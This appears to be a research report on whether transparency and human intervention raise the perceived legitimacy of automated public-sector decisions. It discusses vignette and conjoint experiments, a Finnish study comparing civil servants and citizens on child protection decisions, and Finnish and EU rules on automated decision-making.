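# How transparency and human intervention affect the perceived legitimacy of automated public decisions: experimental evidence from citizens and civil servants

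## What is being automated, and what does perceived legitimacy mean?

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make a decision about a person, or to recommend one to an official. Public bodies use it to award benefits, assess taxes, fine drivers, process visa applications and decide where the police patrol. They hope it will make decisions faster, cheaper and more consistent. Critics say that the software can be wrong or biased, that it applies fixed rules to people whose circumstances do not fit them, and that those people often cannot find out what happened. Telling people how the system works and letting a human intervene are two common remedies in laws and guidelines. Researchers have often used survey experiments to test whether either remedy changes what people think of a decision.

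A refused visa shows where transparency and human intervention can enter an automated decision. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, used a visa refusal and a suspicion of welfare fraud as test cases; the details here are only an illustration. An applicant fills in an online form. Software compares her income with the legal minimum, and a second program may use earlier applicants' records to estimate how likely she is to overstay. The result goes to an official who decides, or straight into a refusal letter. In that letter, the agency can leave out the software, mention it, or give the reason for the refusal (for example, that her income fell short by a certain amount). If she objects, an official may reopen the file or may merely run the same program again.

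### How much of the decision is automated

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) defines automated decision systems broadly to include software that automates decisions about people "either wholly or in part". In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Busuioc (2020) distinguishes fully automated decision-making, where the software's output is the decision, from mixed decision-making, where a human decides or reviews.

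In mixed decision-making, software can assemble the file, flag some cases for closer inspection, score every applicant, or propose a decision that takes effect unless an official objects. The last of these is close to full automation, since it requires no action from the official. Meijer, Grimmelikhuijsen and Bovens (2021), in *De legitimiteit van het algoritmisch bestuur* ("The legitimacy of algorithmic government"), give Dutch examples with different degrees of automation. In Roermond the police experimented with sensors that registered vehicle movements; when the algorithm rated a vehicle as high-risk, officers received an alert and could stop it. Probation officers enter a suspect's age, postcode, income, relationship status and other details into a tool called OxRec, which rates the risk of reoffending as low, medium or high, and they use the rating to advise judges. In student finance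 and traffic fines, where the state makes decisions in bulk, citizens may deal only with an algorithm. In Finland the Tax Administration and Kela, the national benefits agency, also use automated decisions, according to the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*.

Busuioc judged in 2020 that public-sector algorithms mostly inform human decisions and seldom make final ones. That may depend on whether one counts systems or decisions, since a single system for traffic fines produces many decisions. She also points out that examining a decision made by an official with the help of software means looking at both how the software arrived at its output and what the official then did with it.

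The technique matters too. An algorithm is a calculation rule, and in the visa case a programmer wrote the simple rule for the income test. The estimate of overstaying would more likely come from machine learning, in which the software derives its own rules from past data. Meijer and colleagues identify four features of such systems that are relevant to legitimacy: they are complex, it is hard to know how they work, they depend on data from many sources, and they are probabilistic. An agency can state exactly why an applicant failed an income test, but it can at best say which factors weighed most in her risk score, and the score may still be wrong.

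### What an agency can reveal

The term "transparency" is used loosely. *State of the Evidence* (Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023), a literature review for the Open Government Partnership, found no uniform vocabulary for it. Four forms of transparency need to be distinguished.

The least demanding form of transparency is disclosure of use, where the agency tells the applicant only that an algorithm took part. Accessibility means opening the code, data or documentation to inspection. Grimmelikhuijsen, whose definition Valderrama and colleagues report, means inspection by independent experts who can check whether the algorithm complies with the rules. He thinks publishing the code online is not enough, because even experts may fail to see from it how the system affects people. An ordinary applicant gains from accessibility only indirectly, if she believes that someone competent has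 inspected the system.

An explanation is an understandable account of the decision, and it comes in two kinds. A rationale explanation gives the reasons, such as that the applicant's income was below the minimum. A process explanation describes how the agency reached the decision, for example that a program compared her form with the tax register and an official checked the result. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* tested the two kinds separately and together, using a mock version of a system that the Dutch police were using. Its second study added instructions on what a person must do to get the outcome she wants.

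These forms of transparency could easily have different effects. Disclosure may alert someone to software she had never suspected, while a rationale may reassure her or reveal a rule she finds unjust. When an experimenter gives one group all the forms and another group none, the comparison cannot show which form caused any difference between them.

### What a human can do

Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, define human intervention as a person mediating an algorithm's output with the competence and authority to change it. An official lacks real authority if they must sign every refusal but may not depart from the recommendation, and lacks the competence if they don't understand the score well enough to judge when to depart from it.

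Three forms of human intervention recur in the experiments: approval, override and appeal. With approval, no decision takes effect until an official agrees to it. With an override, an official can set aside the system's output before the decision takes effect. With an appeal, the affected person asks for a review afterwards. Approval and override protect her without her having to do anything, but they depend on the official staying alert. Automation bias, the habit of following a recommendation even when other information shows that it is wrong, can undermine that alertness. To appeal, the affected person must know that she can ask for a review and have some idea of what to contest, so an appeal may be of little use to her without an explanation of the decision.

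How much an official can achieve in any of these roles depends on discretion, the room to judge a case individually within the rules. If the law fixes the income threshold and allows no exceptions, a human reviewer can do little more than correct a wrong figure. Governments often want more from human oversight. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), they hope to keep the consistency of algorithms while a person guards against errors and rules too rigid for the case.

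European Union law already requires parts of both remedies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, put their view and contest the decision. Legislation that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, which Annex III defines to include some used in migration, law enforcement and eligibility for public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them and disregard their output, and organisations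 that use them must make sure that the overseers are competent, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. Article 86 gives affected people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 14. Article 86 is in a later chapter, but it depends on the postponed classification rules, so it is doubtful that people can make much use of it before December 2027.

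### Perceived and normative legitimacy

Perceived legitimacy is a person's belief that a decision, or the body that made it, is rightful and should be accepted, even by those it disappoints. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision deserves that acceptance, which depends on whether the agency had the legal power to make it, used correct data, treated similar cases the same way and gave the applicant a real chance to be heard. A refusal can meet all these standards and still seem illegitimate to the applicant.

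People's belief that a system is legitimate can differ from whether it deserves that belief. An applicant may accept a refusal that was based on somebody else's income because the letter was well written. People may also distrust an accurate and lawful system, perhaps because they have read about a different one that failed. Survey experiments measure only the belief, so a high rating is not evidence that a system is sound, and *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* insists on a thorough assessment of legitimacy before anyone discusses benefits. Perceptions still matter because agencies rely on people to cooperate without force, and because a democratic government has some duty to take its citizens' views on procedure seriously.

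Political scientists divide legitimacy into three dimensions: input, throughput and output. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input from output, and later writers such as Vivien Schmidt added throughput. Input legitimacy depends on citizens' preferences shaping what government does, through elections and participation. Throughput legitimacy depends on the process following clear rules and being open to checks. Output legitimacy depends on results that citizens value. A system can do well on one dimension and badly on another. For example, a fraud detection system may catch many offenders (output) while the people it flags get no proper hearing (throughput).

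In *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022) use this division to sort six threats that algorithms pose to government. Their Dutch article with Bovens, published a year earlier, describes two threats for each dimension and the institutional remedies that might address them.

| Dimension | Threats | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Elected representatives lose their grip on decisions that developers and vendors build into the software | Stronger political oversight; full clarity about commercial algorithms; systems that show how their rules have changed |
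| Input | Citizens have no part in the design | Participation in design and monitoring |
| Throughput | The software translates legal requirements badly or invades privacy | A legal test before use; an external supervisor; a data protection impact assessment |
| Throughput | Checks and balances fail because the system is opaque and nobody is clearly responsible | Transparency; a clear allocation of responsibilities |
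| Output | The system costs much and delivers little, or its effects drift over time | Cost-benefit analysis; periodic audits |
| Output | Bias, and the loss of human contact | Critical outsiders in design teams; impact assessments; a right to human contact and to reconsideration by a human |

Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer present transparency mainly as a response to failing checks and balances, and human intervention as a response to unwanted outcomes. Neither addresses most of the other threats they identify. Explaining why a visa was refused, for instance, does not change a contract that lets a vendor keep its method secret from parliament. They therefore argue that no single measure is enough. The threats are also largely normative. A vendor's secrecy, for example, weakens democratic control whether or not any citizen notices it.

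Survey researchers measure beliefs about the same three dimensions by asking respondents to rate statements, typically from 1 (do not agree) to 5 (agree). Input statements concern whether all citizens had the opportunity to take part, or whether people like the respondent could voice an opinion or influence the decision. Throughput statements describe the process as fair, satisfactory or appropriate. Output statements concern whether the process will achieve stated goals, or whether the respondent accepts the decision, agrees with it or is satisfied with it. Averaging statements about acceptance, agreement and satisfaction mixes legitimacy with approval of the result. A respondent may agree with a visa refusal because she dislikes immigration, without considering who or what made the decision, and she may also accept a decision as binding while disagreeing with it. The input statements suit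 policies better than individual visa decisions, in which few people expect the public to have a say.

### Why procedure might matter to the loser

Transparency and human intervention both change how an agency decides, but often leave the decision itself unchanged. Procedural fairness theory, associated above all with the American psychologist Tom Tyler, gives the best-known reason why people who have just been refused might still care about the process. In his work on people's dealings with the police and the courts, those who thought the procedure fair were more likely to regard the authority as legitimate and to comply with it, even when they had lost. In Tyler's account, people attend to four things: whether they could put their side of the matter (voice), whether the authority applied its rules evenly (neutrality), whether it treated them with respect, and whether its motives seemed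 trustworthy.

Surveys also present these as statements. Respondents rate how much they agree that the applicant could express her views, that the agency treated her like anyone else, that it treated her with respect, or simply that the procedure was fair.

The theory has mixed implications for automated decisions. Software that treats every form alike may score well on neutrality, but applicants cannot plead with it. An explanation lets an applicant check that a rule decided her case and not a prejudice, while an official can listen to her. There are grounds to expect each remedy to help, for somewhat different reasons, but the theory alone does not settle which is stronger or whether an official adds anything to an explanation. By the same reasoning, ratings should fall if the explanation exposes a rule that looks arbitrary or if the official looks biased.

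People tend to think better of a procedure when the decision gives them what they wanted. To separate this effect of outcome favourability from the effect of the procedure itself, researchers either give every respondent the same outcome, usually a refusal, or randomly vary both the outcome and the procedure.

### How the experiments work

It is hard to isolate the effect of automation by surveying real applicants, because agencies tend to automate simple cases and leave difficult ones to officials. Any difference in satisfaction might therefore come from the cases. A vignette experiment avoids this problem. The researcher writes a short case, produces versions that differ in chosen details, and assigns them to respondents at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their ratings larger than sampling error can be attributed to the details that varied.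 Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, used a factorial design, varying several factors at once: the type of decision, the procedures that govern it, the input data and the errors in the outcome.

Experiments with fictional scenarios sacrifice some realism because respondents lose nothing when the agency in the scenario refuses a visa. Some respondents also miss the key sentence, so many researchers add a manipulation check, a question that tests whether respondents noticed, for example, that an official took part.

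A conjoint experiment suits questions about trade-offs. Respondents see two profiles side by side, such as two ways of running a visa office, that describe who decides, whether applicants receive reasons, how long they wait and how often the office gets it wrong. A computer sets the level of each feature at random. Respondents choose one profile or rate both, then repeat this with new pairs. The researcher then calculates the average marginal component effect, which is the change in the probability of choosing a profile when one feature moves from one level to another, averaged over the random combinations of the other features. In an invented example, if respondents choose 56% of the profiles in which an official decides and 44% of those in which software decides alone, the effect of having an official decide instead of software is 12 percentage points.

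The researcher can compare that figure with the effect of a shorter wait, which puts procedure and speed on one scale. But the comparison depends on which levels the experiment includes. Waiting time will look far more important if it ranges from a day to two years than if it ranges from four to six weeks. The average also doesn't show how the preference is distributed, since 12 points may come from a mild preference in most people or a strong one in a few.

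The simplest way to study two remedies and how they combine is a 2x2 design, which has two factors with two levels each. *Algorithmic governance* (2025), for instance, studied transparency and human discretion together in Finnish child protection. The invented numbers below are mean ratings from four groups of respondents, who rated the legitimacy of the visa refusal from 1 to 5.

| | No human intervention | Human intervention |
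|---|---|---|
| **No transparency** | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| **Transparency** | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Without a human, transparency raises the rating by 3.4 − 3.0 = 0.4. With a human, it raises the rating by 3.9 − 3.6 = 0.3. The average effect of transparency is the mean of the two, 0.35. The human adds 0.6 without transparency and 0.5 with it, on average 0.55. The interaction is the difference that one remedy makes to the effect of the other: 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. If the remedies simply added up, the group with both would stand at 4.0, and it stands at 3.9, so the second remedy brings slightly less once the first is in place. The same results written as an equation are

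rating = 3.0 + 0.4T + 0.6H − 0.1(T × H),

where T and H equal 1 when the remedy is present and 0 when it is absent. A reader of regression tables has to take care here, because the 0.4 is the effect of transparency when no human is involved, and the average effect is 0.35.

An interaction is also much harder to estimate precisely than an average effect. Suppose that each group has 250 respondents and that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of each average effect is then about 0.06, and both effects are far larger than chance would produce. The standard error of the interaction is twice as large, about 0.13, so an estimate of −0.1 is consistent with a true value of zero. For a 95% confidence interval around −0.1 to exclude zero, each group would need over 1,500 people, more than 6,000 in all. A study of ordinary size that finds no interaction therefore can't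 rule out that the two remedies partly replace each other. A negative interaction could also arise because respondents who already give a 5 for one remedy can't give a higher rating for two.

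## What did Finnish civil servants and citizens say about the same automated decision?

Jaakko Hillo, Isak Vento and Tero Erkkilä presented automated child protection decisions to 842 top-level Finnish public administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 Finnish citizens. Their article, *Algorithmic governance*, was published online in *Public Administration* in September 2025. They randomly varied transparency about the algorithm and human discretion. Both raised perceived legitimacy, with larger effects among the administrators. The researchers conclude that theories about the legitimacy of automated decision-making extend to a Nordic welfare state, where people might be expected to trust the authorities without such safeguards.

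The article's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. It also omits the wording of the case, the statements that respondents rated and any interaction between the two features. It therefore indicates that officials reacted more strongly than citizens, but not how much either feature helps or whether one can replace the other.

### Two abstracts, one project

The abstract of the conference paper *AI in the Public Eye* describes an experiment on an automated needs assessment in child welfare, in which the authorities work out what help a child needs. The researchers were about to survey citizens in the spring of 2024. They had already run an "identical" experiment with 932 Finnish civil servants, in which telling people about the algorithm and involving a human both improved perceived legitimacy considerably.

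The two abstracts almost certainly belong to the same project, since they share the country, the field, the two features and the pair of groups. *Collaboration or Hierarchy* (Hillo, Vento and Sjöblom, 2024) reports a different experiment, also with 932 officials in the Finnish central administration, which suggests that one survey included several experiments. The 2025 article has 90 fewer officials, a drop of almost 10%. Neither abstract gives a reason, but incomplete answers or a decision to keep only senior staff could explain it. The drop would matter if one version of the case led more people to drop out than another, because the groups would then no longer be alike.

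The names of the two features also changed, from "algorithmic disclosure" and "human involvement" in the conference abstract to "algorithmic transparency" and "human discretion" in the article. The later terms may also cover giving reasons for the assessment and letting a social worker judge the case for herself. If the researchers kept the original wording for the citizens, as the word "identical" implies, it is safer to assume that respondents learned only that an algorithm and a human took part.

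### How much the gap can tell

A rough calculation shows how large a gap these samples could detect. Suppose that each respondent judged one of four versions, that equal numbers saw each version, and that ratings had a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The standard error of an average effect is then 2/√N, or about 0.07 for the 842 administrators and 0.035 for the 3,245 citizens. For the difference between the two groups' effects it is

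√(0.07² + 0.035²) ≈ 0.08.

The effect among civil servants would have to be about 0.15 points larger on the rating scale than the effect among citizens before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference. The standard error for an interaction between transparency and human intervention would be about 0.14 among civil servants, so the study could easily miss a moderate interaction.

The larger effects among officials also don't mean that officials rate the assessment more highly. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that officials give an average of 2.4 to the assessment with neither remedy and 3.6 to the one with both, while citizens give 2.9 and 3.6. The remedies together add 1.2 points among officials and 0.7 among citizens, yet the two groups give the same average rating to the assessment with both remedies and differ on the one with neither. With other numbers, officials could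 rate every version higher than citizens do, or every version lower, and still show the larger effects. An agency that wanted to know whether its staff and the public agreed would need each group's average rating for each version.

### Why officials might react more strongly

*AI in the Public Eye* predicted that citizens would value disclosure more than civil servants do, because transparency and openness carry strong normative connotations that might influence civil servants less. The larger effects among civil servants contradict this prediction. They also fit poorly with the paper's second prediction, that citizens would be more reluctant to leave the decision to an algorithm because they presumably knew less about AI. On that reasoning, human involvement should have reassured citizens more than civil servants.

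Neither abstract reports a test of why the groups differ, so every explanation below is a conjecture.

Knowledge of AI can explain the gap only if it has the opposite effect from the one the researchers presumed. People who know how such systems fail may better understand the value of a human check or a disclosure, while people who don't may see little difference between the versions of the case. Researchers could test this by asking participants factual questions about AI before showing them the case. If knowledge is the cause, human checks and disclosure should have larger effects on people with higher scores within each group, and well-informed citizens should respond much like officials.

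Another possibility is that officials value discretion because it is part of their own work. *What Are the Priorities of Bureaucrats?*, a set of hypothetical choice experiments with more than 900 procurement officials in Finland and Germany, found that they had substantial discretion and regarded overly rigid regulation as the biggest threat to procurement. Such officials may see software that applies fixed rules as another form of rigid regulation. But procurement is very different from child protection, and the top-level administrators in the Finnish study do not assess children, so an algorithm would not have reduced their own discretion. Professional interest also gives officials no obvious reason to favour transparency, which exposes their agencies to complaints, so it could explain at most the half of the pattern that concerns human discretion.

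The most plausible explanation may be that officials, who read dense documents for a living, read the survey more carefully than citizens, some of whom skim. If only some members of a group notice the sentence that differs between versions, the group's average effect shrinks in proportion. Suppose the remedy adds 0.5 points for anyone who notices it, and 90% of officials but only 60% of citizens do. The measured effects will then be 0.45 and 0.30, even though the two groups hold the same view. A manipulation check would reveal the difference in attention. But dropping everyone who fails the check is risky, because the people who notice an algorithm may differ from those who notice a social worker, and the comparison would no longer be random.

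Education could produce a similar gap, because senior administrators are mostly graduates. Comparing them with graduates in the citizen sample would show how much of the difference is related to holding public office.

Officials may also know the law. An administrator may give a low rating to an assessment that involved no human, or that used an algorithm nobody told the family about, because she thinks the agency broke the rules. A citizen who doesn't know the rules wouldn't have this reason to object.

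### What Finnish law allows

Finland had no general legislation on automated decisions before 2023, although its tax and social insurance authorities already used them for large numbers of routine cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) found that Finnish authorities were planning more automation under pressure to save money, while others questioned whether existing law permitted it. Full automation was the most contested. According to *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025), the Parliamentary Ombudsman and parliament's Constitutional Law Committee both identified serious problems and called for a general law.

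One problem was responsibility. Section 118 of the constitution makes each civil servant individually answerable for what he or she does in office, but when software makes a decision, it is hard to identify who acted. The immigration service proposed to hold the manager of the service liable, and the tax administration held "process owners" liable. The committee dismissed the immigration service's proposal as formal and artificial, and the Ombudsman took much the same view of the tax administration's approach.

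Parliament approved new rules on 23 February 2023. They took effect on 1 May, with an 18-month transition for systems already in use, according to *Automated decision-making* by the pension insurer Varma. The main provisions are in chapter 8b of the Administrative Procedure Act (Finlex, 2003). Under section 53e, an authority may let software conclude a case without a person's approval if nothing in the case requires individual consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the part that does. The software must follow processing rules that people wrote beforehand. Machine learning therefore cannot make the final decision by itself, but it may still assist an official, according to the legal scholar M. Suksi, cited by Mäntylä and colleagues. German law also limits full automation to cases without discretion, but does not rule out systems that learn from data in those cases.

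Finnish law requires a version of both remedies. Section 53g requires the authority to state in the decision that software resolved the matter and where the person can find the implementation decision, the document by which the authority put the system into use. This amounts to disclosure of use with a little accessibility added. Section 53f allows automation only if the person can request a correction free of charge, except where the software grants the whole claim and nobody else is affected. A human must handle the request, apart from narrow exceptions in areas such as tax. Finns who lose an automated case can therefore appeal to a human, but the law does not require a human to approve the decision before it takes effect.

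Agencies describe similar arrangements. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, passes a case to an official if it needs further investigation or an individual assessment. The Legal Register Centre (Oikeusrekisterikeskus) explains in *Automated decision-making* that it issues a separate decision for each type of matter it automates, stating the grounds for automation and the applicable laws. Finnish Customs sends some cases suitable for automation to staff as a quality check, selecting them partly at random, and does not automate sanctions against customers.

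The reform deals with responsibility largely through documentation. An authority must record who is in charge of preparing the rules, testing the system and checking its results, and must document the processing rules clearly enough to prove that they are lawful and do not discriminate. Employees who are not civil servants carry similar criminal liability when they do this work. The limit on what authorities may automate is still a weak point, because somebody must decide which matters need no individual consideration. Mäntylä and colleagues report the concern that statutory wording can contain discretion that is hard to recognise. They also report the concern that the people who turn this wording into rules make choices of their own.

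Child protection falls well outside that boundary. Finnish social workers have the authority to make decisions on their own, according to *Social Worker Decision-Making and Use of Discretion in Finnish Child Welfare*. They must weigh a child's welfare, special needs, risks and best interests, and *Measuring the scope of social workers' assessments in Finnish child welfare* (2025) notes that the country has no common framework for doing so. An authority would struggle to turn such an assessment into processing rules, so the version of the experiment without a human seems to describe something that Finnish authorities are not allowed to do.

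The version with a human is more realistic, but the law requires less transparency there. Section 53g applies when software has resolved the matter, so a social worker who uses a risk score to help her decide does not have to tell the family about it under that section. This is the one field where the experiment shows that both groups value disclosure, yet the clearest duty to disclose an algorithm does not cover its most likely use.

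### Why it matters whether officials and citizens agree

Hillo, Vento and Erkkilä present their comparison as a test of whether elite and mass opinion agree. Administrators have discretion over how a policy works in practice, and democratic government rests on the support of citizens. If the two groups want different things from automated decisions, an agency can depart from the public's wishes without any politician deciding that it should.

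Finnish officials also influence the rules on automation. In their May 2026 seminar presentation *Algoritmit julkisessa päätöksenteossa* ("Algorithms in public decision-making"), Erkkilä, Kostas and Mölsä describe a planned change to the law on digital services that would let authorities use AI-based automation when advising the public. Public organisations, including cities and municipalities, pushed for this change, whereas supervisory bodies initiated the 2023 rules on automated decisions. The presenters expected a government bill in early June. They say that ethical scrutiny of automated advice has fallen largely to organisations' own staff, ministry officials and the supervisory bodies' written comments. Administrators' views on transparency may therefore influence a law before citizens hear of it.

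There is some evidence that officials' attitudes affect what they are prepared to do. *Trust, collaboration, and participation in governance* (2024) found that administrators in the Finnish central government who trusted citizens' capacity to participate were much more willing to carry out participation schemes. This willingness is closer to conduct than a general opinion is, though it is still only a survey answer.

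*Fair governance with humans and machines* argues that citizens' views matter for democratic responsiveness and compliance. Officials do not always share those views. In *Future of Tax Audits*, Zieser, Brezina and Eberhartinger found that taxpayers and tax auditors differed in how they saw electronic audits and their effect on compliance.

In the Finnish experiment, citizens and officials want the same safeguards, and officials appear to want them more. The reverse would be more worrying, because officials who cared less than citizens might drop human review to save money and not see why anyone minded. Officials who care more might instead insist on more review than the public would choose if it knew about the delay. However, few respondents in either group can have been parents or children in a child protection case. Most administrators and most citizens can agree on a procedure that treats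 those families badly, and their agreement would not justify it.

### What a described case can show

Erkkilä and colleagues observe that survey experiments have quickly become a central method in research on algorithmic government. The Finnish study is a good case for asking how far we can rely on them, because its subject is so unfamiliar to most respondents.

The survey respondents judged the procedure as bystanders, and none of them stood to lose a child. Bystanders' views are worth studying because bystanders vote and pay taxes, but they are weak evidence of how a parent who receives the assessment would see it. She may care far more than the respondents about being able to talk to someone, or she may care only about the result. Respondents also read only a few sentences, one of which mentioned the algorithm, while a parent gets a long letter in which that sentence may come near the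 end. She may overlook it, which can make the effect of disclosure smaller in practice than in a survey.

It is also hard to change one detail in a story without changing what readers assume about others. Respondents who learn that a social worker takes part may assume that someone visited the family, that the assessment took longer, that it was more accurate, or that there is a person to blame if it goes wrong. The experiment shows that a social worker's involvement and the assumptions it prompts together raise perceived legitimacy, but not which of them is responsible. If people are responding to an imagined home visit, an official who approves assessments from a desk will disappoint them. Disclosure has a similar problem, because an agency that admits to using an algorithm may simply seem honest. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by stating the time taken and the error rate in every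 version, which makes the text longer, or by asking respondents afterwards what they had assumed.

Surveys of officials are also harder to interpret because officials know what they are supposed to believe. *Do public administrators overstate their support for good governance?* (2025) examined this in Finland with a list experiment, which randomly splits participants into two groups. One group sees a few harmless statements, and the other sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any single one. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement. If the averages were 2.1 and 2.8, for instance, the estimate would be 70%. If 90% said yes when asked directly, the 20-point gap would suggest that some people gave the answer they thought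 they should. The Finnish study found considerable bias of this kind in administrators' stated support for transparency, participation and responsiveness.

The comparison between officials and citizens still holds if officials rate every version of the case half a point higher out of politeness, because the half point cancels out when the researcher subtracts one version's rating from another's. The comparison is distorted only if the mention of transparency itself prompts the polite answer, which would inflate the measured effect of transparency. The list experiment makes that a real possibility, but it did not cover human discretion.

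Social desirability may have enlarged the effect of transparency among officials, but it is unlikely to have created the whole pattern. Participation is another principle that Finnish administrators overstate their support for, yet officials in the experiment by Hillo and colleagues rated collaborative governance as less legitimate than hierarchical bureaucracy. They evidently felt free to give an unfashionable answer about a specific case. Vignettes may make this easier because respondents don't have to give a view on a principle, and those who see only one version can't tell what the researcher is comparing.

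The strongest test is to compare survey answers with behaviour. Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto did this in 2015 using Swiss referendums. Some municipalities used to hold votes on whether individual foreign residents should become citizens, and voters received a short description of each applicant. The researchers estimated how features such as country of origin had affected those votes, then showed invented applicants with the same features to a sample from the same population. The survey results came close to the votes. A paired conjoint design came closest, with estimates within about two percentage points of the real effects on average.

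That is encouraging for conjoint experiments and somewhat less so for single vignettes. But the Swiss survey closely resembled the real task. In both, people read a brief description of a stranger and said yes or no, without giving anything up themselves. Rating the legitimacy of a child welfare assessment has no such real-life counterpart. Citizens don't vote on assessments, and the families concerned learn about them in quite different circumstances.

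An agency could get closer to an answer by randomly varying its letters, so that some mention the algorithm and others also name an official to call, and then counting complaints and appeals. Even those counts would need careful interpretation. A parent who learns how the authorities reached their assessment may think better of them and still appeal, because she now knows which fact they got wrong.

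## Does explaining a decision raise its legitimacy?

In the Finnish experiment, transparency probably meant only telling people that an algorithm was involved. An explanation gives them more information. Researchers who have tested explanations of public decisions have mostly found that they raise ratings, but the ratings were usually of trust or fairness, which are close to perceived legitimacy but not the same. Researchers also explain this effect in different ways.

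### The argument for giving reasons

In *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020) argue that reasons are enough. An agency that wants the public to accept its decisions should justify them and should not open the whole process to everyone. Their example is a sketch from the British comedy *Little Britain*, in which an official types in a claimant's details and announces, "Computer says no." They point out that turning the screen round to show the claimant an inscrutable algorithm would only make the scene more absurd.

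They divide the process into three phases. Decision-makers first set the system's goals and decide how to weigh them when they conflict. In a programme to renovate public buildings, for example, they might weigh how long ago a building was last renovated against cost-effectiveness. Programmers then build the system, choose the training data and decide what error rates are acceptable for different groups. Finally, the agency uses the system. Full transparency would mean publishing the deliberations from the first two phases, the data, the source code and records of how the agency uses the system. Under what the two call transparency in rationale, the agency instead gives reasons at each phase and says who is accountable.

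One argument for full transparency is that officials behave better when the public is watching. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht reply that officials with an audience find it harder to change their minds or to ask questions that sound stupid, and machine learning requires many such questions. Code simple enough for the public to follow would also be easier to game. They doubt that openness would help people understand the system or feel in control of it, because few could find what matters in so much material and some would suspect that the published code was not the real code. People who can't follow any of it might still see openness as fair, but real decision-making is messier than the ideal, and seeing it may disappoint them.

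On this view, giving reasons keeps most of the benefits. Reasons are short enough to read, and a person can learn from them whether she has grounds to complain and to whom. Officials who know they will have to justify a decision have a motive to weigh it properly beforehand. Giving reasons also signals respect. In one of the paper's examples, a bank's software refuses a loan and shows the customer how much collateral she needed and what share of people with less collateral had defaulted. She can then dispute the refusal with a clerk.

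The obvious weakness of relying on explanations is that an agency can make up a respectable reason after the event, and only access to the process would expose it. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht respond by citing Daniel Naurin's research on European Union lobbyists, who present serious arguments even behind closed doors. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a lobbyist has to persuade someone who can say no, whereas an agency sending a refusal letter has already decided. Their better answer is that auditors and researchers may still inspect the system. They oppose opening it to the general public for the sake of perceived legitimacy.

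They admit their analysis contains many assumptions and guesses. Much of the evidence behind it concerns decisions made by people. For instance, Jenny de Fine Licht, Naurin and two colleagues ran vignette experiments on decision-making in schools. According to The Living Library's *When does transparency generate legitimacy*, they found that transparency can generate legitimacy but called the idea of a straightforward positive link naive.

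They also use "rationale" more broadly than this report has so far, because theirs can include a short account of how the decision was made. So an experiment that compares a rationale explanation with a process explanation doesn't test their main claim. A closer test compares giving people an explanation with giving them access to the algorithm.

### Explanation against access

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen compared how accessibility and explanation affect how trustworthy people find decision-making. Respondents judged either a visa case, in which the official had little discretion, or a welfare fraud case, in which the official had a lot. Explanation had a stronger effect than accessibility, which Grimmelikhuijsen concluded is not enough on its own. Part of the effect carried over to the human decision-maker, so people may also have less trust in an official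 who relies on an unexplained program.

The effects were not robust across the two cases. Discretion is one possible reason, but the cases also differ in other ways. A visa refusal ends a procedure, while a suspicion of fraud starts one and involves an accusation. Residents of a country can also more easily imagine claiming welfare there than applying for a visa to enter it. To isolate the effect of discretion, a researcher would have to use the same visa case twice, once with a fixed income threshold and once with room for exceptions.

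Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, repeated the experiment in China. Explanation again raised trust, accessibility also mattered, and transparency had larger effects in the high-discretion case. This may be because people can often guess why an applicant failed when the law fixes the answer, so an explanation adds less than it does when the decision involved judgement. Discretionary decisions are also the hardest for an agency to explain accurately, especially if a risk score played a part.

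Accessibility seemed to have a larger effect in China, but the two countries may not really differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accessibility raised trust by 0.25 points in one country and 0.10 in the other, each with a standard error of 0.10. The first effect is statistically significant and the second isn't, yet the difference between them is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.14, which could easily be chance. If the countries do differ, the reason may be cultural. Perhaps respondents in China had more confidence in the experts who would inspect the algorithm, or found an offer to open it up more unusual.

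The two studies support de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht's claim that explanations help. The Chinese result fits less well with their claim that the public needs nothing more. It doesn't contradict their proposal, though, because they accept inspection by independent experts, which is what Grimmelikhuijsen means by accessibility. Neither experiment addressed the harms they expect from publishing officials' deliberations.

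### Advice from a police computer

The Dutch police use the Intelligent Crime Reporting tool to assess reports of online trade fraud, such as fake web shops. It advises some people not to file a report. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments with a mock version of the tool. Every participant tried to report a fraud and received the same recommendation, followed by an explanation that depended on their group. The experiments recorded participants' opinions and whether they then chose to file the report.

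In the first experiment, with 717 participants, explaining the process, the rationale or both raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. In the second, with 1,005 participants, the added instructions had what Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues called a "limited but real" effect on trust.

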